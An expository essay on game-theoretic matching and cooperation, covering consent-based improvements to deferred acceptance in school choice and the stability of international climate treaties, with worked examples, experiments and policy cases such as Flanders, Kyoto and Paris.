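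Bando (2014), in *On the existence of a strictly strong Nash equilibrium*, proves that deferred acceptance always has a strictly strong equilibrium if the schools' priorities are public. One such equilibrium produces the same assignment as the efficiency-adjusted mechanism with full consent. Li (2018), in *Applications of game theory in many-to-one matching problems*, sets out Bando's method for finding it. The method runs deferred acceptance, removes the students who applied in the last round, and repeats with the remaining students. Each student then submits a list of the schools they got, ordered from their last run to their first.

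Student 3 makes the last application in the first run and therefore submits only C. In the second run, student 1 gets B and student 2 gets A immediately. Student 1 submits B followed by A, and student 2 submits A followed by B. With these rankings, student 1 gets B, student 2 gets A and student 3 gets C.

Only student 3 could still gain. If student 3 applies to A after all, A rejects student 2, who displaces student 1 from B, who displaces student 3 from A. Everyone returns to the baseline because students 1 and 2 listed second choices, so student 3 gains nothing by applying. Student 3 can't get B either, and neither of the others can help student 3 into a better school while keeping their own first choice.

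The theorem is a weak reason to expect this outcome. Student 3 has to submit a ranking that can't help student 3 and might hurt. If student 1 carelessly submitted only B, student 3 would get A by ranking honestly but still get C by listing only C. Honest rankings also remain a strong equilibrium, which produces the worse assignment, and student 3 has no reason to prefer either equilibrium because both lead to C. A consent form lets a student do the same favour without anyone having to work out an equilibrium.

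Li also shows that threats can upset some of these equilibria. In an example with five students and four schools, two students hold their second choices and want their first. They submit new rankings that, if nobody else reacts, return everyone to the original deferred acceptance assignment. This would move a third student from their first choice to their last. That student does better by cooperating and accepting their third choice, which lets the other two have their first choices. Strictly strong equilibrium doesn't rule out this kind of deviation, because one member of the group ends up worse off than before. But the two students take a risk by making the threat, since both would drop to their third choices if the third student didn't cooperate.

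### Why an improvement rewards false rankings

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues prove that a mechanism is not strategy-proof if it always gives every student a school they like at least as much as their deferred acceptance school and sometimes gives a student one they like more.

To see why, suppose that student 1 actually prefers the schools in the order B, C, A. Everything else in the example stays the same, and student 3 consents to waive priorities.

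| Student 1 submits | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, A (honest) | 1 at C, 2 at B, 3 at A | 1 at C, 2 at B, 3 at A |
| B, A, C (false) | 1 at A, 2 at B, 3 at C | 1 at B, 2 at A, 3 at C |

If student 1 is honest, no improvement is possible, because student 2 would give up B only for A, and student 3 already has a seat at A, their first choice. By pretending to like A, student 1 gets a seat there and in effect trades it for B.

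The false ranking moves student 3 from their first choice to their last. The mechanism still satisfies the Pareto constraint, because nobody does worse than under deferred acceptance with the submitted rankings. But student 1 changed that baseline by submitting a false ranking. If student 3 had refused consent, the false ranking would have left student 1 at A, their real last choice, and student 1 would have done better to be honest. Consenting is therefore guaranteed not to hurt a student only if the other students' rankings don't depend on whether that student consents. Renegotiating programs have the same weakness, since a player who expects an improvement may choose a different default.

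A court in Amsterdam raised this concern in 2015, when it ruled that students could not swap places after the city had assigned them. Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten (2022) quote the ruling in an experimental study also called *School Choice with Consent*. The court reasoned that families would rank popular schools highly, whether or not they wanted them, to have something to trade. It also objected that a swap could let a student with a bad lottery number get ahead of one with a better number.

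To prove this in general, suppose a mechanism improves on deferred acceptance by sometimes moving a student to a school they prefer, T. Now suppose a second student is in the same position but would accept only T. Deferred acceptance leaves the second student without a place, because otherwise the first student could have got T under deferred acceptance by listing it alone. The new mechanism places the same students as deferred acceptance, because deferred acceptance leaves no seat empty that a student would prefer to their own assignment. The second student is therefore still without a place, but could get T by submitting the first student's ranking.

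The theorem establishes that a false ranking will sometimes benefit a student, but not that students will find one. Student 1 has to predict how the others will rank the schools and whether student 3 will consent, and a mistake leads to the worst school. Tang and Zhang note that Kesten proved that ranking schools honestly is an equilibrium when students have little information about one another.

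### How much New York could gain

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues estimated the possible gains for about 79,000 eighth-graders who applied to New York high schools in 2006–07. Many of the schools placed applicants in broad priority groups, and a lottery decided the order within each group. Deferred acceptance treats a lottery number like any other priority, so it may reject a student only because another applicant drew a better number.

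If the city undid the harmful effects of the lottery while respecting all real priorities, about 1,500 students (1.9%) could move to schools they preferred without hurting anyone. If it also overrode real priorities, about 4,300 more (5.5%) could gain. But about 34,900 students (44% of applicants), or roughly eight for each additional student who gained, would then see a school they preferred admit someone it ranked below them.

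More than 90% of these conflicts involved programmes that ranked applicants themselves. Such a programme might admit the student it preferred, which could undo the improved assignment after the city announced it. In Boston, by contrast, the researchers found negligible gains from giving up either strategy-proofness or stability.

The estimates assume that families would submit the same rankings even under a system that could reward false ones. They also come from letting students trade places, not from Kesten's mechanism, which might create fewer conflicts. Doğan and Ehlers (2021), in *Minimally unstable Pareto improvements over deferred acceptance*, prove that any efficient assignment that avoids some of the conflicts created by Kesten's mechanism must create new ones, though it may have far fewer in total.

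### An experiment on consent

Cerrone and colleagues tested the mechanism with 500 participants, whose earnings depended on which school they got. In each of 20 rounds, groups of five ranked five schools with one seat each. The participants knew everyone's payoffs and priorities. One treatment used ordinary deferred acceptance, and the other three used versions of the efficiency-adjusted mechanism. Participants could choose to waive their priorities in the first version, waived them unless they objected in the second, and had to waive them in the third.

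| | Deferred acceptance | Consent | Right to object | Enforced waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient assignments | 6% | 44% | 55% | 80% |
| Honest rankings | 44% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| Decisions to waive | – | 52% | 55% | – |

The possible gains were large by design. If all five participants rank honestly, deferred acceptance gives them 41 points in total, and the enforced waiver gives them 90. One of the five gets their last choice, worth 3 points, under both mechanisms.

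More surprisingly, participants were more honest under the mechanism that isn't strategy-proof. Under deferred acceptance, over half of the rankings were false, although a false ranking could never help the person who submitted it. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that people may have ranked honestly under the new mechanism because it was too complicated to manipulate. They deliberately didn't tell participants whether honesty was the best policy. A school authority using deferred acceptance can truthfully tell families that it is, so the difference in honesty might be smaller in practice.

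The first experiment used a single set of preferences and priorities. The published version of *School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024) used three sets, including two in which some participants could gain by submitting a false ranking under the new mechanism. The new mechanism again led to more efficient assignments and more honest rankings than deferred acceptance.

Almost half of participants refused to waive their priorities, although the researchers told them that waiving them would never affect their own assignment. Cerrone and colleagues think distrust of the mechanism is a more likely explanation than spite. Making consent the default did not reliably change how many people consented. Enforcing the waiver prevented refusals but made people rank schools less honestly, perhaps because the ranking was then the only thing they could control.

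Cerrone and colleagues also report losses for participants who would get their last choice if everyone ranked schools honestly. These losses are consistent with the mechanism's guarantee, which applies only when the two assignments being compared are based on the same rankings, because people submitted different rankings in the different treatments. Under deferred acceptance, these participants could get a better school only when somebody else ranked dishonestly, and dishonest rankings were more common in that treatment.

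### Students who never gain

Some students can't benefit from any improvement on deferred acceptance. Ortega, Ziegler and Arribillaga (2024), in *Unimprovable Students and Inequality in School Choice*, prove that these include everyone without a place and everyone who got the school they ranked last. In the New York calculations, about 5,600 applicants had no place under deferred acceptance, and the same number had none after both improvements.

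Under the constraint, a student can get a better school only through a trade, so a student whose school nobody else wants has nothing to trade. Student 3 is in this position. The last school to receive an application during deferred acceptance has never rejected anyone, so no student prefers it to the school they got. A student who got their last choice was rejected by every other school, so theirs must be the school that rejected nobody. Since some school always receives the last application, at least one student never gains.

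One criticism of the Pareto constraint is that it can rule out an assignment most students would prefer, and no mechanism that satisfies the constraint can avoid this. In one of Ortega and colleagues' examples with six students, deferred acceptance gives one student their first choice and another their last. A different assignment would give five students their first choice and the remaining student their second. The constraint forbids it because the remaining student gets their first choice under deferred acceptance.

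Real data show a similar pattern. Ortega and colleagues cite a study of secondary schools in Budapest, which uses deferred acceptance. The worst-off student with a place got their 13th choice under both deferred acceptance and the efficiency-adjusted mechanism. Another efficient assignment would have given everyone their sixth choice or better, but only by making some students worse off than under deferred acceptance. Ortega and colleagues also show that, in a broad class of cases, a school that admits only advantaged or only marginalized students under deferred acceptance still does so after the adjustment.

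### Which students should gain?

Even among students who could gain, the efficiency-adjusted mechanism may help very few. Knipe and Ortega (2025), in *Maximum Implementable Improvements over Deferred Acceptance*, construct an example for any number of students above four in which all but one could gain but the mechanism helps only two. With seven students, they get these choices:

| Student | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted mechanism | Largest improvement |
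|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third | First | Second |
| 2 | Third | First | Second |
| 3 | Third | Third | Second |
| 4 | Third | Third | Second |
| 5 | Third | Third | Second |
| 6 | Third | Third | First |
| 7 | Second | Second | Second |

Both improvements satisfy the Pareto constraint, and both are efficient. Students 1 and 2 prefer the smaller one because it gives each of them their first choice, while the larger one gives them their second. Aliceland and Bobbesia faced the same selection problem, except that here the authority chooses for everyone.

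Knipe and Ortega propose a mechanism that always helps as many students as the available consents allow. It runs in polynomial time, and for a given set of rankings, consenting never gives a student a worse school. But students can manipulate it, and it may override more priorities than Kesten's mechanism. They prove that some conflict between helping the most students and limiting overridden priorities is unavoidable. Any efficient improvement on deferred acceptance that keeps the set of overridden priorities minimal, in Doğan and Ehlers' sense, will sometimes help only two students when all but one could gain. But in other cases, Kesten's mechanism both helps fewer students and overrides more priorities than an available alternative.

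The seven-student example is a worst case. Knipe and Ortega cite a result that in large markets with random preferences and priorities, every efficient improvement tends to help nearly everyone. In New York, however, at most about 7% of applicants gained.

In *Justifiable Priority Violations*, Ortega and Arribillaga (2026) replace consent with a test of whether a student has a reasonable complaint. They call an improvement justifiable if every student whose priority it overrides either gains from it or couldn't gain from any improvement. A student who could have gained but didn't can fairly ask why the authority overrode their priority to help somebody else.

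By this standard, the authority could make the swap between students 1 and 2 without asking student 3, who can't gain from any improvement. Both improvements in the seven-student example also pass the test, because neither overrides the priority of anyone left out other than student 7, the only student who can't gain. So the test limits whose priorities the authority may override, but it doesn't determine who should gain.

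A justifiable improvement exists whenever deferred acceptance is inefficient, but it may not reach full efficiency. Ortega and Arribillaga give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one that no other justifiable assignment improves on. They also prove a limit on mechanisms that never penalize consent and always produce an assignment that can't be improved without overriding a refusal. In some cases, any such mechanism will choose an inefficient assignment even though an efficient one would have respected every refusal.

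In simulations and in data on 64,893 Chilean students, the new algorithm helped more students than the efficiency-adjusted mechanism did at realistic rates of consent, but it protected priorities less. The comparison assumes that students rank schools honestly. Because the algorithm improves on deferred acceptance, the theorem of Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues applies to it too, and students will sometimes gain by submitting false rankings.

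### Has anyone adopted it?

No school system appears to use the efficiency-adjusted mechanism or either of the newer alternatives. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, has come closest. A Flemish decree of May 2019 requires that no two students end up preferring each other's places to their own. Deferred acceptance violates this rule in the three-student example.

The Flemish education ministry began work on the efficiency-adjusted mechanism that year. Cerrone and colleagues reported in 2022, and again in 2024, that the mechanism still needed a legal reform before it could start. In October 2026, Ortega and Arribillaga mentioned Flanders only as an authority considering alternatives to deferred acceptance.

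## Emission treaties among many countries

No authority can assign emission cuts to sovereign countries. Each country decides for itself whether to join a climate treaty, and it can usually leave later. Cutting emissions, or abatement, is costly for the country that does it, but the benefits reach every country, including those that do nothing.

A model with ten identical countries is enough to show the problem. Each unit of abatement is worth 1 to every country, and abating q units costs q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Country i's payoff is

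u_i = (q₁ + … + q₁₀) − q_i²/2.

A country acting alone abates until one more unit would cost it more than 1, the unit's benefit to that country. It therefore abates 1 unit, whatever the others do. The baseline is 10 units of abatement in total, and each country's net benefit is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If all ten act together, they count each unit's benefit to all of them, so each abates 10 units and gets a net benefit of 100 − 50 = 50.

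The full treaty is a large Pareto improvement, but a country can do even better by leaving it. If the other nine continue without the leaver, they count only the benefits to nine countries, so each abates 9. The leaver abates 1 and gets 81 + 1 − 0.5 = 81.5. The other nine drop from 50 to 41.5, which is still far above the baseline of 9.5, so a rule against pushing anyone below it would allow the departure.

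### Why the stable treaty is small

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that no third party can enforce. Such a treaty is usually considered stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, a test that comes from research on cartels. The test assumes that the other members stay in the treaty and adjust their abatement to the new membership.

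When a treaty has m members, each member abates m units and receives a payoff of m²/2 − m + 10, while each outsider abates 1 unit and receives m² − m + 9.5.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| 8 | 34 | 65.5 | 51.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 65.5 |
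| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

A member of an m-country treaty stays if it gets at least as much as it would as an outsider to a treaty of the other m − 1. This condition simplifies to (m − 1)(m − 3) ≤ 0, so the largest stable treaty has three members. Its members are indifferent between staying and leaving, and no outsider wants to join because its payoff would fall from 15.5 to 14. A treaty of two is also stable.

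All ten countries do better than the baseline, but the treaty achieves only 48 of the possible 405 points of gain, or about 12%. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) derives the same limit of three members for any model with linear benefits and quadratic costs. Making abatement cheaper or more valuable doesn't raise the limit, because it increases the gain from leaving in the same proportion as the gain from staying. The limit doesn't depend on the number of countries either, so with 100 countries, a treaty of three would achieve about 0.1% of the possible gain.

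### When one departure ends the treaty

Tulkens and Chander (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, reach the opposite conclusion by assuming instead that if some countries leave, the rest go back to acting alone. A country that leaves the full treaty by itself then gets 9.5 instead of 50.

Groups can't gain by leaving either. If s countries leave and make their own agreement, each gets s²/2 − s + 10. This is highest when nine leave together, but the 41.5 each then gets is still less than under the full treaty. The full treaty is therefore in the core.

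If the remaining countries instead keep a treaty among themselves, small groups gain by leaving. Two countries that leave together get 66 each, and three get 53.5 each. Four would get only 44 each, so they would stay.

### Would the others really give up?

After one country leaves, the other nine get 41.5 each by continuing and 9.5 by giving up, so they have a strong reason not to carry out the threat. The leaver can reasonably expect them to continue, just as a suspect who defects can expect the victim to waive a penalty in return for a small payment.

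*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) describes a middle view proposed by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis. A country thinking of leaving a treaty should work out who would leave next, rather than assume that the treaty will survive intact or collapse. Suppose one of five members leaves. A second member then raises its payoff from 14 to 15.5 by leaving too, and the treaty shrinks to three. The first country to leave also ends up with 15.5, less than the 17.5 it had as a member, so a treaty of five holds.

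By the same reasoning, a treaty of eight also holds, because one departure would lead to others until five members remained. The full treaty doesn't hold, because if one country left, a second would follow and the treaty would settle at eight, which gives the first leaver 65.5. Eight members achieve about 76% of the possible gain, so foresight helps a great deal, provided that indifferent members stay.

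When the game is repeated, countries can punish cheating. If one country secretly cuts its abatement to 1 while the others abate 10, it gets 90.5 until they find out. If all ten then act alone forever, it gets 9.5 in every later period. The threat of this deters cheating as long as countries value the next period's payoff at least half as much as the current one. But after a defection, all ten would prefer to forgive it and go back to getting 50 each. Barrett's 1994 paper therefore considers a repeated game in which countries can renegotiate punishments, and finds that treaties among many countries still achieve little.

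The ten-country model shows why such punishments are difficult. If the other nine countries cut their abatement equally, each would have to go down to 5.5 or less to stop the defector from getting more than 50. Even if the defector made amends by abating 10, the nine would get only about 44 each, so they would rather forgive it.

A punishment works better if only some countries carry it out. Suppose five of the nine cut their abatement to 1 for one period, while the other four and the defector abate 10. The five get 54.5 each, so they have no reason to forgive early. The defector gets 5, which is low enough to deter cheating if countries value the next period at least 90% as much as the current one. But the four innocent countries also get 5 each in that period, less than they would with no treaty.

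Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, finds that the largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation ranges from fewer than three to at least 200, depending on the problem.

Harstad describes a response that the remaining members might want to carry out. If a country stays out, they can sign a short agreement and hope that the country joins the next one. Short agreements discourage investment in green technology, because a country that has already invested can cut emissions cheaply and so will have to accept a tighter limit in the next negotiation. The members then invest less and emit more, which hurts the outsider. This can make a much larger treaty stable, but only if gaining one more member is worth the delay.

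A treaty could also charge countries for leaving. Grabisch and colleagues find that exit costs can lead to larger stable coalitions. In the ten-country model, an exit charge of 31.5 would keep all ten countries in the treaty. However, a country that never joined wouldn't pay the charge, and could still get 81.5 if the other nine went ahead with the treaty.

Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, separates whether countries ever reach a global agreement from whether it lasts. In the model, countries keep making and cancelling agreements, and they anticipate what will follow. Cancelling an agreement also cancels any wider agreement built on it. Heitzig proves that a global agreement, once reached, lasts forever, even if any one member can cancel it. A country that wanted to cancel wouldn't have signed, because it could have made the same move before signing.

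Reaching the agreement is harder, because signatories measure their gains against the situation when they sign. A country that does well under the current arrangement wants it as the baseline, while others may prefer to wait for a different one. Heitzig proves that countries will reach a global agreement if there are only three, if they are impatient enough, or if their disagreements over shares are small compared with what each gains from cooperating. It is not known whether the process can otherwise continue forever without a global agreement. These results assume unlimited side payments. Without them, a global agreement would still last, but countries would be less certain to reach one.

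### Payments between unequal countries

Equal cuts may leave some countries worse off if climate change affects them less. Suppose each unit of abatement is worth 1.5 to each of five vulnerable countries and 0.5 to each of the other five. The total benefit of each unit is still 10, so every country should abate 10 units under the full treaty.

| | Each vulnerable country | Each other country |
|---|---|---|
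| No treaty | 13.9 | 4.9 |
| Full treaty, no payments | 100 | 0 |
| Full treaty with payments | 74.8 | 25.2 |

Without payments, the less vulnerable countries would lose by joining. Tulkens and Chander's solution adds financial transfers so that no coalition can do better on its own, given their assumption about what outsiders do. Because benefits are linear here, each country bears a share of the total extra abatement cost equal to its share of the total benefit. A vulnerable country receives 15% of the benefit, so it bears 15% of the extra cost, or about 74.1. Its own extra abatement costs only 48.9, so it pays the remaining 25.2 to the less vulnerable countries.

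The core also contains other divisions. The vulnerable countries could keep anywhere from 32 to 93 each, with the others getting the rest, so there is considerable room for bargaining over who benefits most.

### Must every state come out ahead?

In the ten-country example, the countries that suffer most from climate change pay those that suffer least. The principle that a climate treaty must leave every state better off by its own judgment could require such payments in practice. *International Paretianism* (Posner and Weisbach, 2013) defends this principle, which comes from their 2010 book *Climate Change Justice*. They present it as a test of feasibility rather than justice.

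Posner and Weisbach argue that a climate treaty should leave no state worse off, mainly because states have almost always entered only treaties that meet this condition. For example, the United States supported the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, after concluding that it would benefit from cutting those chemicals even if it acted alone. Posner and Weisbach doubt that the United States would accept a treaty that cost it $150 billion and brought it $50 billion in climate benefits. They accept that a state's interests can include moral aims, but think that states mostly pursue wealth and security. Their condition doesn't determine how the gains are divided, so a treaty could meet it and still give poor countries most of them.

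Passing this test doesn't make a treaty feasible. The full treaty among ten identical countries gives each of them 50 instead of 9.5, but a country that expects the other nine to go ahead without it can get 81.5 by staying out. Budolfson (2021), in *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change*, adds that a large country might refuse a payment that would leave it better off, in order to hold out for a bigger one.

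Critics also object to who would pay. Kelleher's review of the book, *Eric A. Posner and David Weisbach, Climate Change Justice*, quotes the book's claim that a treaty "could well require side payments to rich countries like the United States", possibly from countries as poor and vulnerable as Bangladesh. Gardiner, in *In Defense of Climate Ethics*, calls this the "polluted pay" principle and compares it to extortion. Someone who pays protection money may be better off than if they had refused, but the person collecting it had no right to make the threat. Gardiner also doubts the payments are feasible, because the most vulnerable countries have little that large emitters want.

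John Broome, a philosopher whom Budolfson quotes, similarly argues that the people harmed by emissions in effect bribe the emitters to stop, and that both sides benefit only compared with an unjust status quo. Posner and Weisbach reply that using their principle doesn't mean endorsing the status quo, only assuming that it will continue unless states agree to change it. This is a fair defence of the principle as a prediction, but a treaty that pays countries according to what they would otherwise have emitted also rewards them for planning to emit more.

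Budolfson questions whether payments from poor countries to rich ones could satisfy the constraint. In a standard economic model by William Nordhaus, an optimal worldwide carbon price lowers output in every region until nearly 2100, compared with no climate policy. People alive today therefore have no surplus to share, and moving money between countries can't make all of them better off. The gains come later, so a Pareto improvement has to shift some of the cost to future generations, who will probably be richer. But if costs can be shifted this way, rich countries can compensate their current citizens from their own future gains and don't need money from poor countries such as Bangladesh. Russia and Canada may be exceptions, because they may lose little from climate change.

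How to measure the gains is also open to dispute. Kelleher notes that an efficient treaty guarantees a surplus large enough to compensate everyone only if costs and benefits are measured by what people would pay or accept. If they are measured in years of healthy life, no realistic treaty would leave every party at least as well off.

Budolfson's main reply is that other states can change what is in a state's interest. For example, treaty members could impose tariffs on countries that stay out. In the model with ten identical countries, a tariff that costs a lone outsider more than 31.5 makes joining the better choice. If it costs less than 72, the outsider still gets more than the baseline of 9.5. Members willing to impose a tariff between these amounts could therefore make every country want to join without pushing any of them below the baseline.

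Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommends separate but linked agreements for individual greenhouse gases. Casari and Tavoni (2024), in *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, tested a simplified version of the climate club proposed by Nordhaus. Participants cooperated more than in an ordinary public-good game, but the total surplus was no higher.

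### Treaty experiments

In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) tested the theory of small treaties, using payoffs of the same form as in the ten-country model. Players first decided whether to join a coalition. When the rules required members to maximize their joint payoff, few joined, and the group did only slightly better than with purely voluntary contributions.

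Finus and Maus predicted in 2008 that a less demanding treaty would attract more members. In the ten-country model, if each member abates only 0.35 units for every member of the treaty, then with all ten in, each abates 3.5 and gets 28.88. A country that leaves gets 28.85, so the full treaty is barely stable, and it achieves nearly half the possible gain. The researchers also tested this prediction in their experiment, but lowering the requirement didn't attract more members.

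A different rule worked better, in which each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding on all of them. With this rule, a country can't lower its own obligation without lowering everyone else's. If all ten countries in the model have to take part, one that proposes 1 sends the whole group back to the baseline and gets 9.5. The threat to dissolve the treaty is then carried out automatically. A country can safely propose 10, because the rule never obliges it to contribute more than the others.

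More players joined under this rule, but some still stayed out, and their free riding made members less willing to contribute. When everyone had to take part, groups often came close to the best possible outcome, but real countries can refuse.

Other experiments also suggest that the way people negotiate matters. Upadhyay (2025) studied players who differ in how much they care about whoever gets the lowest payoff. Players contributed more when they could form coalitions first, because this sorted them by how much they cared. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues tested side payments as a way to limit geoengineering, which is deliberate intervention in the climate. In theory the payments should have restored efficiency, but in the laboratory they had only a modest effect, especially with more than two parties. Results improved when a structured procedure replaced informal deals between pairs.

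These experiments are a limited guide to real negotiations. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviews 165 studies, 53 of which modelled climate treaties or discussed what the results meant for such treaties. In 148 of the studies, players started with no existing level of cooperation, whereas real countries already cooperate, but too little. All the participants were students in 92 studies, and only 21 included people such as climate policymakers or workers in affected industries. The review also cites two studies in which cooperation in a game may not have been a good predictor of how much people gave to buy carbon credits.

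### Kyoto and Paris

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, 37 countries committed to reducing their emissions. Canada withdrew in 2011. The Paris Agreement of 2015 includes nearly every country. Both treaties have many more members than the three that the simple model predicts. Harstad says other economists have called this mismatch the "Paradox of International Agreements".

But the number of members is a poor measure of a treaty's success. Under the Paris Agreement, each country proposes its own contribution. In the ten-country model, all ten could sign a treaty requiring each to abate 1, but each would still get 9.5 because it would abate 1 without the treaty. Grabisch and colleagues cite a result by Pavlova and de Zeeuw that, when countries differ, large treaties are stable only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good. Barrett judged that Kyoto's limits were too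 generous and that tightening them would not help without a way to enforce both participation and compliance.

As Grabisch and colleagues note, the United States has also left the Paris Agreement. Neither treaty dissolved when a member left, which supports Barrett's assumption more than Tulkens and Chander's. But countries that had promised only modest cuts had little to gain by abandoning them in response, so these departures don't show what would happen under a treaty that required deep cuts. Harstad thinks two global climate agreements are too few to learn much from without theory.
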